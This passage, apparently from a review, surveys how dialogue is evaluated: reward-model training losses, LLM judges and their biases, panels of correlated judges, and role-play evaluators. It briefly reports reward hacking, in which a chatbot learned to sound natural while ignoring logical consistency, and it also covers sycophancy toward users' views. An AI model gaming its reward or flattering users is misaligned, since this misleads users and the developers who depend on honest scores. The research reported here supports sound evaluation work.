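*Regression* predicts the rating itself instead of comparing replies. The usual loss is the squared error, so predicting 3.2 for a reply that people rated 4 gives a loss of 0.64. The scores keep the meaning of the original scale, so a developer can set a threshold for replies that are good enough to send. On the 0-to-4 scale that Wang and colleagues used, 4 means perfectly helpful, but their best Bradley-Terry model gave benchmark replies scores between −33.5 and 2.65.

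But ratings miss small differences. When annotators gave two replies the same helpfulness rating, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. Ratings and comparisons can even conflict. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a pair of replies where raters mainly explained what was good about each, while people comparing them noticed that one sounded "a bit unnatural".

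Developers can also train a classifier for each criterion. Annotators answer a question such as "Did the tutor give away the answer?", and the model learns to output the probability of a yes. *RLBFF* (2025) converts this into a score by subtracting the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes", so a probability of 0.8 becomes ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Its model takes the criterion as text along with the reply, so it partly resembles a prompted judge. Criterion classifiers show which criteria a reply failed, but someone has to decide how much each criterion counts, whereas annotators weigh the criteria implicitly when they choose which reply they prefer.

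A *margin* adds the strength of a preference to the Bradley-Terry loss. The developers of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, subtracted a number $m$ from the score gap, with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

When the gap between the two scores is 0.8, adding a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.80, so training pushes the scores further apart. Lambert notes that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after its benefits shrank with scale.

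Wang and colleagues instead tried multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, which is like repeating the pair. This can reverse a ranking. If 70 people slightly prefer A (weight 1) and 30 strongly prefer B (weight 3), the weighted count is 70 to 90, and B gets the higher score.

The researchers had both ratings and preferences for the same replies, so they could compare the methods fairly. They trained each model from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 comparisons between assistant answers.

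| Training method | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The difference between regression and the weighted loss is well within sampling error, so the choice of format seems to matter little as long as training uses the strength of the preferences. Combining the two kinds of label helped somewhat. None of these results come from specialised dialogue, where ratings are usually noisier.

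Strength labels may also depend on who collects them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used one company's annotators for English, science and code, and another's for other languages. The first group mostly reported clear preferences, while the second group's ratings clustered around no preference. The companies may have trained their annotators differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier. If the training differed, a reward model trained with a margin based on these labels would partly learn the companies' rating habits.

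### A margin for subjective labels

In role play, people may disagree about which reply is better, let alone by how much. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, avoid asking for strength labels by calculating a margin from the model itself. Their reward model keeps its original output layer beside the new one, so it can still compute how likely it would be to write any given reply. The *Act-Adaptive Margin* is

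$$M = L(y_{\text{rejected}}) - L(y_{\text{chosen}})$$

where $L$ is the negative log-probability of a reply. $M$ is positive when the model would be more likely to write the chosen reply than the rejected one. It takes the place of $m$ in the margin loss. With a score gap of 0.8, a pair with $M = 1$ has a loss of 0.80 and a strong influence on training, while a pair with $M = -1$ has a loss of 0.15 and much less influence. That limits the damage when a label is wrong. A small extra term in the loss preserves the model's ability to write in character, since the margin depends on it.

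Fang and colleagues trained one model on 4,873 expert comparisons of how well replies fitted a character's background, and another on 4,600 comparisons of how attractive the character was. The base model had seven billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each version agreed with human labels.

| Version | Consistency, seen characters | Consistency, new characters | Attractiveness, seen characters | Attractiveness, new characters |
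|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 62.2 | 50.8 | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| With Act-Adaptive Margin | 73.8 | 63.4 | 73.6 | 59.2 |
| With margin and self-labelled data | 74.4 | 64.4 | 73.8 | 62.6 |

On new characters, the plain Bradley-Terry model did little better than chance. The full method averaged 69.4 per cent accuracy for consistency and 68.2 per cent for attractiveness, about 13 points more than Bradley-Terry on each, and most of the gain came from adding the margin. Whether 69 per cent is good depends on how often people agree with each other about these pairs. If they typically split 70 to 30, no evaluator could do much better.

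However, the margin reduces the influence of any label that contradicts the model's own writing habits, whether the label is a mistake or reflects expert knowledge the model lacks. In the published formula, $L$ is also a sum over the reply's tokens, so a long rejected reply raises the margin simply by being long.

### How many labels, and from whom?

A few thousand good comparisons can train a usable model, and adding more improves it slowly. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues increased the number of human-labelled pairs from 2,250 to 4,800, and average accuracy rose from 58.8 to 61.3 per cent. They also trained the model on new pairs it had labelled itself, using those it was most confident about, and on rewritten versions of difficult pairs. With 2,250 human-labelled pairs to start, four rounds of this training raised accuracy to 62.1 per cent. With 4,800, accuracy peaked at 63.1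 per cent after two rounds and fell back to 61.3 after four, probably because the model had begun to learn its own errors.

The quality of the labels can matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues report that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on any of three older datasets answered at most 60 per cent of the hardest chat questions in RewardBench correctly. The same kind of model trained on HelpSteer2 answered more than 80 per cent correctly.

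Three labels for each of 5,000 pairs cost between $15,000 and $150,000, at one to ten dollars a label. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small, and warns that buyers often throw away much of the early batches. He also advises collecting labels on replies from the model the developers plan to train, or a closely related one. A tutoring company that switches to a new language model may therefore need new labels.

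*HelpSteer3-Preference* required science annotators to have a relevant degree and code annotators to have experience as software engineers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that leading AI companies still pay human specialists even though they own the strongest models. This shows that the companies value specialists' labels, but it doesn't show how much those labels improve a reward model.

Lambert describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and labels from a language model as the reverse. In 2024 Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with a rival whose training data included GPT-4's judgments. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on test questions labelled by humans. On those labelled by GPT-4, the rival led by 11 to 19 points, which suggests it had learned GPT-4's particular preferences.

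### What happens to ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave annotators no tie option so that they would not avoid choosing, and its successor also excluded pairs without an overall preference from reward-model training. A model trained this way is trained on no examples of two replies labelled equally good. If the test set also excludes ties, the model's accuracy looks better than it would on ordinary conversations.

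There are ways to keep them. In 1970 Davidson added a single parameter, δ, that sets how common ties are. With $p = e^r$ for each reply,

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\delta\sqrt{p_A\,p_B}}{p_A + p_B + \delta\sqrt{p_A\,p_B}}$$

If δ is 1, two replies with equal scores tie a third of the time, and replies whose scores differ by 3 tie 18 per cent of the time. An older version by Rao and Kupper shifts the Bradley-Terry curve instead, so that a reply has to outscore the other by a certain amount before it is likely to win. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts both for training language models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that modelling ties improves preference learning, but calls for human-labelled datasets that include them.

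### Unwritten standards and shortcuts

To see whether written reasons help, Wang and colleagues trained some models to write out the annotators' reasons before naming the better reply, and another to name only the better reply. The model trained without reasons scored 90.0 on RewardBench, against 88.1 for the best model trained on the full reasons. Perhaps it learned more useful patterns from the choices than the annotators could describe. The dataset was small and the reasons were free-form, so better explanations might change the result.

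Raters can also follow unwritten conventions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three prompted judges and two "decision models", classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On three of four dialogue datasets, all three judges and one of the classifiers, Jev, gave lower average marks than the human raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, though they call this explanation exploratory. A reward model trained on those ratings could learn any such conventions.

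A reward model would pick up its raters' biases. Lambert lists several known ones, including preferences for long replies, certain formatting, particular openings, and agreement with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) checked 15,000 human comparisons for 24 features and found that people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's views. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives written principles that could explain a set of preference labels, so that developers can look for unwanted principles.

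Sometimes the easiest pattern for a reward model to learn is where a reply came from. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets contains answers by ChatGPT and by Reddit users. A rule that uses only the source of an answer predicts 68.1 per cent of the human labels, and none of the evaluators did significantly better. A reward model could reach the same accuracy on these labels by recognising ChatGPT's style. A tutoring dataset would have the same flaw if every preferred reply came from a teacher and every rejected one from a language model.

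Developers can also create shortcuts by accident. To make some rejected replies clearly worse, Fang and colleagues removed descriptions of the characters' gestures and tone of voice. A model trained on enough of these pairs may learn to reward such descriptions even when they don't improve the reply. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a reward model for humanlike conversation that judged replies without their context. The reward model did reasonably well on its own, but a chatbot trained on its scores learned to sound natural while ignoring logical consistency, a case of reward hacking.

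An ordinary held-out test won't reveal that a reward model relies on a shortcut if the shortcut also works on the held-out pairs. RewardBench's maths questions contained such a shortcut, because the correct answers appeared in a box and the wrong ones after a heading. A better check uses pairs in which the shortcut favours the worse reply, such as a short question that helps a pupil paired with a long, polished explanation that does the work for her.

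### What a score costs

A trained reward model reads the conversation and outputs a number, which takes about as much computation as generating one token. A judge that explains its verdict may generate hundreds of tokens. Rao and Callison-Burch compared prompted judges with two decision models, which are not specialised dialogue reward models but also return scores without writing an explanation. At September and October 2026 prices, the decision model Jev made about 5,000 judgments for six cents, or roughly one cent per thousand. Three of the cheaper prompted judges cost between 29 and 325 times as much, or about $0.37 to $4.10 per thousand. Neither decision model was significantly less accurate than the judges in more than 6 of 27 comparisons.

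The gap is similar for a stronger judge. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 cost $10.70 to $27.20 per thousand items in October 2026, compared with $0.06 to $0.73 for a decision model. The items were records of AI agents at work, not conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 took 7 to 10 seconds per item, and the decision model took about 0.3 seconds.

The labels still cost money. If they cost $15,000 and a language model judge costs $20 per thousand scores, a reward model becomes cheaper than the judge after about 750,000 scores, ignoring the cost of training and running the reward model. A company that checks 3,000 conversations a month would take about twenty years to reach that number, while a single training run that scores eight replies to each of 100,000 prompts would need 800,000 scores.

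## How a general-purpose language model judges a conversation

A developer controls a general-purpose judge's verdicts by choosing the model, writing the prompt, and deciding how to turn the model's output into a score.

### Inside one judging call

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes its full judge prompts, which show what a call can contain. The pairwise prompt first describes the task of comparing two conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document. It then provides the document, the two transcripts (labelled A and B) and the criteria, which define seven flaws, such as contradicting an earlier turn or refusing a question that the document answers. The judge must count evasive or disorganised replies as heavily as factual mistakes. Finally, the prompt requires an answer made up of an analysis, the number of the worst turn, a letter for the type of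 flaw, and a verdict of A or B.

The judge writes its analysis before its verdict because a language model writes in order, and each word depends on the words before it. If the verdict came first, the analysis could only justify it. This probably matters less for recent models, which can reason at length before they begin the visible answer.

The pointwise prompt contains one conversation and defines a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 10 means the conversation has no weak turn, 4 to 6 means it has one clear but moderate flaw, and 1 to 3 means it has a severe flaw or several problems.

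A program then reads the letter or number from the output, which is simple but discards information about how close the decision was. If the model's provider exposes the probability of each permitted answer, the program can instead average the scores, weighting each by its probability. For example, probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.35 for the scores 1 to 4 give a mean of 3.1, while probabilities of 0.05, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.10 give a mean of 2.6, even though 3 is the most likely score in both cases.

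Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *LLM-RUBRIC*, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, to judge 223 conversations. Taking the mean reduced the typical error from 1.19 to 0.90 points on a four-point scale. The correlation with users' satisfaction rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, so the judge predicted satisfaction poorly with both methods.

### Finding one planted flaw

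Tang and colleagues designed RankJudge so they would know the right verdict in advance. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about machine-learning papers, biomedical research or company filings. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in a single turn. In the other, the assistant faces the same kind of difficulty and handles it well. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user in the better conversation also asks something the document doesn't cover, and the assistant admits it doesn't know. A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

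Automatic checks and later filtering reduced 1,200 conversation pairs to 652. Tang and colleagues then rated 21 judges with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating each verdict as a match between a judge and a pair, which the judge wins if the verdict is right. On the resulting Elo scale, also used in chess, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b came last with 762. The pairs have ratings too, so the scale can be used to estimate how often each judge would be right on a pair of a given difficulty.

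| Judge | Rating | Missed clarification (median pair, 1525) | Invented answer (median pair, 849) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

A judge can spot an invented answer by checking it against the document. A failure to ask for clarification is harder to spot because the reply looks reasonable, and the judge has to notice that the question had two meanings. Weaker judges tended to label every flaw as evasion. At the bottom of the ranking, the share of verdicts labelled evasion was 42 percentage points too high.

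A judge's price was a poor guide to its rank. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, scored 1695 and beat several better-known models. It cost $2.30 per thousand comparisons, less than a tenth of the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On 100 of the pairs, Tang and colleagues also had the judges score each conversation alone. This produced a similar but not identical ranking of judges (Spearman correlation 0.81). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations over 4 points higher than the flawed ones on the ten-point scale, while the three weakest judges each had a gap of less than 1 point.

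Tang and colleagues checked 120 RankJudge pairs by hand and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, mostly among the hardest. They removed those 17 and the hardest 5 per cent of the rest. A more basic limit is that RankJudge contains no human ratings of quality. It measures whether a judge can find a known flaw, but people may disagree about how much that flaw matters.

### Judging recorded conversations

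*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* uses human ratings. The September 2026 study tested four open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, two of them a generation old. The first test used CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers who talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered a survey about how the conversation went. Across 1,636 conversations, the best judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.32 with the speakers' ratings.

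The judges looked much better on easy pairs, which matched one of the 91 most successful conversations with one of the 35 least successful. The best judge picked the more successful conversation 94 per cent of the time, but always choosing the longer transcript was right 83 per cent of the time. On 1,000 ordinary pairs, every judge was right less than 70 per cent of the time, and choosing the longer transcript was right 61 per cent of the time.

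The second test used 200 new voice conversations, in which callers booked or changed a flight with one of four AI systems or a human agent. Human raters compared the conversations on how well the agent did the task and how human it sounded.

| Evaluator | Task (%) | Humanness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the shorter conversation | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| Best judge on each criterion | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| One human rater against the others | 84.2 | 86.7 |

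The better conversations tended to be longer in CANDOR and shorter in the flight calls, presumably because strangers who enjoy a conversation keep talking and a caller who has her ticket hangs up. A judge that always favoured longer conversations would therefore score well on CANDOR and badly on the flight calls, regardless of what was said, so a judge's accuracy should be compared with that of a simple length rule as well as with chance. None of the four judges was among the strongest models of 2026, so the results are more informative about cheap judges that a company can run itself than about the best ones available.

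### Position, length and other biases

Judges can favour the conversation that appears first. In the CANDOR comparisons, the two older models, Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2.5-Omni, picked the first one about 90 per cent of the time. Developers usually address this with *order swapping*, in which they run each comparison in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of runs and reveals the bias, but it doesn't show which conversation is better when the verdict changes. A judge that always picks the first conversation produces only ties. Randomising the order, as Tang and colleagues did, requires only one run per comparison and stops either system from gaining on average, but individual verdicts can still be wrong.

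Position bias seems weaker in newer models, at least on easy cases. Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model, judged each easy CANDOR pair in both orders and was right 91 per cent of the time. When a verdict changes with the order, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so this can have happened on at most 18 per cent of the pairs. The model's accuracy on the ordinary pairs was only 65 per cent, so its bias could be much larger there.

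Earlier judges also had a well-documented preference for long replies. RankJudge required each flawed turn to match the other turns in length and tone. This stops a judge from winning by preferring length or polish, but it also means the benchmark can't show whether the 2026 models it tested still have such a preference. The "disorganised" pairs show a related weakness. In one, both replies make the same corrections to a user's mistake, but the worse reply starts with a minor technical detail and reaches the main point halfway through. Judges found pairs of this type almost as hard as missed clarifications, so they can easily overlook poor organisation when the facts are right.

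A model also has an advantage when it judges its own work, and this clearly persists in 2026. GPT-5.5 came second in RankJudge, whose conversations it had written. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference. However, one model wrote both conversations in every pair, so neither judge was choosing its own text over a rival's. A model may find it easier to recognise flaws that it planted itself. In either case, a developer shouldn't use the same model to write a test and to judge it.

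Judges can also be too lenient. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. The judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the correct feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the incorrect feedback. At these rates, a system whose feedback is correct 80 per cent of the time would appear to be correct about 92 per cent of the time, and one at 60 per cent would appear to be at about 88, so a 20-point difference would shrink to about 4 points. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) estimates and corrects this bias by regression, using human-checked outputs from a few older models. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges, however, were harsher than people on most datasets.

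### Separate criteria and written reasoning

A rubric with separate criteria can show why one conversation is better than another only if the judge scores each criterion separately. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found that judges often don't. On Arena-Hard Auto, a test of chat assistants, correlations between most of the criteria were above 0.93, as if the judges had formed one impression and repeated it for each criterion. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the criterion scores also explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in its overall verdicts.

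Hashemi and colleagues asked the judge each question in a separate call so that one answer could not influence the next. Separate calls don't make the answers accurate, however. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's ratings of whether the chatbot had cited sources, but only 0.03 with their ratings of whether it had repeated itself.

Evidence for making the judge write out its reasoning is also weak. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found no systematic improvement with judges from the GPT-4o period. In RankJudge, Tang and colleagues tried to fix Claude Opus 4.7's errors with four new prompts. They added hints about commonly confused flaws, then a compulsory comparison of possible flaws, then strict decision rules, and finally five diagnostic questions to answer before deciding. None of these prompts made Opus 4.7 as accurate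 as the older Opus 4.6 was with the original prompt.

Tang and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.7, which adjusts the length of its own reasoning, often reasoned too little. It used about 550 tokens per comparison, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 1,700. But longer reasoning does not guarantee better judgments, since many judges with middling results used 7,000 to 10,000 tokens. The most useful advice from this experiment is to try another model before working at length on the prompt.

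### The same answer every time

Some developers run a judge several times to check whether its scores are stable. This is useful because *Rating Roulette* (2025) documents judges whose ratings change when the same prompt is run again. But stable scores can still fail to separate good conversations from bad ones, as they would if a judge gave every conversation 70 out of 100.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured the stability of judges' scores separately from their agreement with people. Nine people and two judges scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times.

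| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Noisy labels can't explain the judges' poor agreement with the human raters, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.97. Differences in answer length don't explain it either, since controlling for length changed the judges' correlations by less than 0.03. Averaging scores over repeated calls removes random variation, but the judges' scores varied very little between calls.

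The correlations are weak evidence about current judges of dialogue, because both judges are small models from 2024 and the answers were single replies by GPT-2, a tiny model by modern standards. But the distinction between stability and accuracy applies to any judge.

### Agreement from task to task

A model's good result on one kind of conversation is weak evidence that it will judge another kind well. Bavaresco and colleagues assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human judgments, and tested 11 models on it. The table gives Spearman correlations for GPT-4o on four dialogue datasets and, for comparison, one recipe dataset. The last column estimates how well one human rater's scores correlate with the pooled human scores.

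| Dataset | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Switchboard | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Persona-Chat | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |

For Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations, people rated how plausible it was that the last reply belonged to the dialogue. Topical-Chat and Persona-Chat each have several ratings, including more subjective ones. Every model's ratings of how engaging a text was correlated only weakly with people's. GPT-4o did better than the typical human rater on recipes but much worse on both chat datasets, so how hard a task is for people does not fully explain how hard it is for the judge.

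The judges also agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features that language models also pick up. If so, a judge that agrees closely with crowd workers could agree less with experienced teachers or counsellors.

GPT-4o is now old, but Omar and colleagues found that the variation persists in newer models. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human ratings from the task at hand before using it. This check requires some human labels, even though the judge can rate conversations without them.

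### Adapting a judge with a few hundred ratings

A developer can also use those ratings to improve the judge's scores. The least demanding option is the rescaling described earlier, for which 32 rated conversations were enough. Rescaling with CANDOR ratings reduced the differences between judges' score distributions on the flight calls by about 80 per cent. However, rescaling cannot correct a judge that ranks conversations in the wrong order.

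Hashemi and colleagues go further and learn how to combine a judge's answers to several questions. Their method, LLM-Rubric, leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small network that reads its output:

1. The researchers write a rubric. Theirs had nine multiple-choice questions about an IT-help chatbot. Eight covered specific qualities, such as naturalness, conciseness and the choice of sources, and the ninth was about the user's overall satisfaction, from 1 to 4.
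2. The judge answers each question in a separate call, and a program records the probability of every permitted answer.
3. All these probabilities go into a neural network with two small hidden layers. Some of the network's weights are the same for all human raters, and others are specific to one rater.
4. The network outputs the probability of each score that a particular rater might give. The mean is the prediction.

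For rater $a$, the first layer computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\big((W + W^{a})\,\mathbf{x}\big)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ contains the judge's answer probabilities and a constant, $W$ the shared weights, and $W^a$ the adjustments for that rater. The shared weights might learn that missing sources usually lower satisfaction. The adjustments might learn that one rater cares unusually strongly about sources, or almost never gives a 4.

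The network was trained on 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to 250 simulated conversations. Training first covered the answers to all nine questions and then focused on satisfaction. For the test, 13 of the same annotators rated 223 conversations they had held with the chatbots. The judge was again GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Method | Typical error | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average rating | 0.82 | – |
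| Unadapted judge, satisfaction question only | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Adapted judge, satisfaction question only | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Adapted judge, all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| The same, without rater-specific weights | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The full method cut the unadapted judge's error by more than half and more than doubled its correlation, using far fewer ratings than most reward models need. Asking about specific qualities mattered a lot, since adapting the satisfaction question alone was barely better than guessing the same score every time.

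The two columns are hard to reconcile, though. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.82, a predictor with a correlation of 0.35 should have an error of at least about 0.77 (0.82 × √(1 − 0.35²)), but the reported error is 0.42. This may be because the correlations are averages within each rater, while the errors cover all raters together. If so, much of the reduction in error would come from learning which raters are harsh, which doesn't help a developer choose between two conversations. The correlation of 0.35 is the safer guide to how well the method ranks conversations.

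Hashemi and colleagues also gave the network the annotators' own answers to the eight specific questions, and the correlation rose to 0.72. The combining network therefore works well with good input, and the weak part was GPT-3.5 Turbo's assessments of the conversations. A current model would probably do better. It is less clear how well the network transfers to other subjects, because the training and test conversations were all about the same Microsoft products. Subasic and colleagues' mixture of judges, a similar idea from 2026, lost much of its advantage on new collections.

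### When several judges agree

Another way to improve on a single judge is to have several judges vote. As with averaging human raters, this helps less when the errors are not independent.

Suppose three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time. Judges A and B prefer the first conversation, and judge C prefers the second. If their errors are independent, the odds are 4 to 1 that the first conversation is better. If B always copies A, there are only two independent votes, one for each conversation, and the odds are even. A majority vote picks the first conversation in both cases.

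A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel of $n$ is worth when the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five small open models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Stronger models shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 comparisons of assistant answers, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Similarly, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, among more than 350 models, the more accurate ones had highly correlated errors even when they came from different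 companies.

Adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent for the three strong judges alone. Independent errors are useful only if the judges are also reasonably accurate.

Treating correlated votes as independent can also produce false confidence about which system is better. In up to 28 per cent of the samples Hossain and colleagues drew, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference, but a test that counted each conversation pair once did not.

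Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, try to avoid counting the same evidence more than once when judges' votes are correlated. Their statistical model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, has one number for each judge's tendency to vote yes and one for how strongly each pair of judges votes together, beyond what the true answer explains. In the simpler version, the links between judges are the same whatever the true answer is, and the best decision is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the correlations. In the fuller version, the links can depend on the true answer, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence about that answer, but this version needs more data.

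The method doesn't need human labels. It starts with a guess at each answer, uses the guesses to estimate how reliable the judges are and how closely they are linked, improves the guesses, and repeats. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* gives results for ten judges on three yes-or-no tasks.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Allowing for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
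| Relevance of a retrieved text | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.912 |
| Toxicity | 0.695 | 0.694 | 0.792 |
| Quality of a summary | 0.561 | 0.737 | 0.806 |

These large gains are compatible with the results in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), although the two seem to conflict. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the panel was equivalent to only about two independent judges. Standard methods of reweighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges, but those methods assume that judges err independently, an assumption that Balasubramanian and colleagues drop.

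Kohli also found that the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel. On one dataset, it was right 84.2 per cent of the time, against 77.7 per cent for the panel. The best single judge is a harder standard to meet than a majority vote, but a developer needs human labels to identify it.

Labels are also the only protection against an error that all the judges share. If all ten judges mistake a confident tone for a correct answer, their votes will not reveal the mistake. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting method. When they did this for eight outside datasets about factual accuracy, with 100 human-labelled examples for each, the result was a plain majority vote every time.

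## Role play and humanlike conversation

In role play, a chatbot speaks as a character, such as Harry Potter or a detective the user has invented, and tries to stay consistent with that character's personality, knowledge and way of talking. A helpful and polite reply can be bad if the character is supposed to be rude, so an evaluator trained on ordinary assistant answers could easily misjudge such replies.

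### An early win for specialisation

In 2024 Tu and colleagues released CharacterEval, a Chinese-language test of role-play chatbots built from 1,785 conversations in novels and scripts. Its thirteen criteria fall into four groups: conversational ability, consistency with the character, attractiveness, and personality back-testing, which checks whether the chatbot's personality matches the character's. They also trained a reward model, CharacterRM, on human ratings, and its scores correlated better with human judgments than GPT-4's scores did.

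GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use CharacterRM. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it for CharacterEval scores and another trained evaluator for CharacterBench, which has 22,859 human-labelled samples.

These two evaluators can rank the same chatbots differently. In *CPO*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and a fine-tuned chatbot with only seven billion parameters. CharacterEval scored the small chatbot higher (3.29 to 2.95), while CharacterBench scored DeepSeek-R1 higher (3.77 to 3.33). The benchmarks use different conversations and criteria, so neither evaluator is necessarily wrong, but a developer choosing between the two chatbots could have picked either one depending on which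 benchmark they used.

### RoleRM against general evaluators

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares many more evaluators on a new benchmark, RoleRMBench. Each item has one character description and conversation history, followed by two alternative last replies. Three annotators, all with at least a master's degree in language processing, judged which reply was better.

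Ding and colleagues also trained a reward model, RoleRM, from an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each evaluator agreed with the annotators. InternLM2-20B had the highest reported average among the general reward models.

| Ability | Pairs | RoleRM | InternLM2-20B | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | CharacterRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
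| Narrative | 54 | 90.7 | 70.4 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 59.3 |
| Scene transitions | 66 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Role consistency | 71 | 80.3 | 67.6 | 66.9 | 66.2 | 56.3 |
| Following instructions | 50 | 94.0 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 72.0 |
| Safety | 59 | 91.5 | 66.1 | 78.8 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| Coherence over several turns | 63 | 82.5 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| Attractiveness | 68 | 88.2 | 75.0 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 55.9 |
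| Reported average | | 88.3 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 67.6 | 61.1 |

The number of pairs follows from the published percentages. For example, the narrative scores of 90.74 and 70.37 per cent are 49 and 38 out of 54. The test has only 431 pairs in total, so an average near 70 has a margin of error of about 4 points. RoleRM's lead is far too large to be chance, but the test can't rank InternLM2-20B, GPT-4o and GPT-5. For a single ability, the margin is about 12 points.

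The paper's summary gives RoleRM's advantage as over 24 per cent. This is a relative gain; RoleRM leads InternLM2-20B by about 18 percentage points.

Better general data also seems to help. The first Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.5, barely above guessing, and the second version, built on the same model, scored 64.2. That is still 24 points behind RoleRM, which has the same number of parameters.

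CharacterRM's result counts most against specialisation. Learning to predict ratings on one role-play test, CharacterEval, did not make it a good evaluator on another, RoleRMBench, where it scored 8 points below GPT-4o. Unfamiliar criteria don't explain this, because it scored close to chance on character consistency and attractiveness, which are two of CharacterEval's four groups of criteria. Language may be part of the reason, since CharacterEval is in Chinese and RoleRMBench also draws on English collections.

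### From rankings to training pairs

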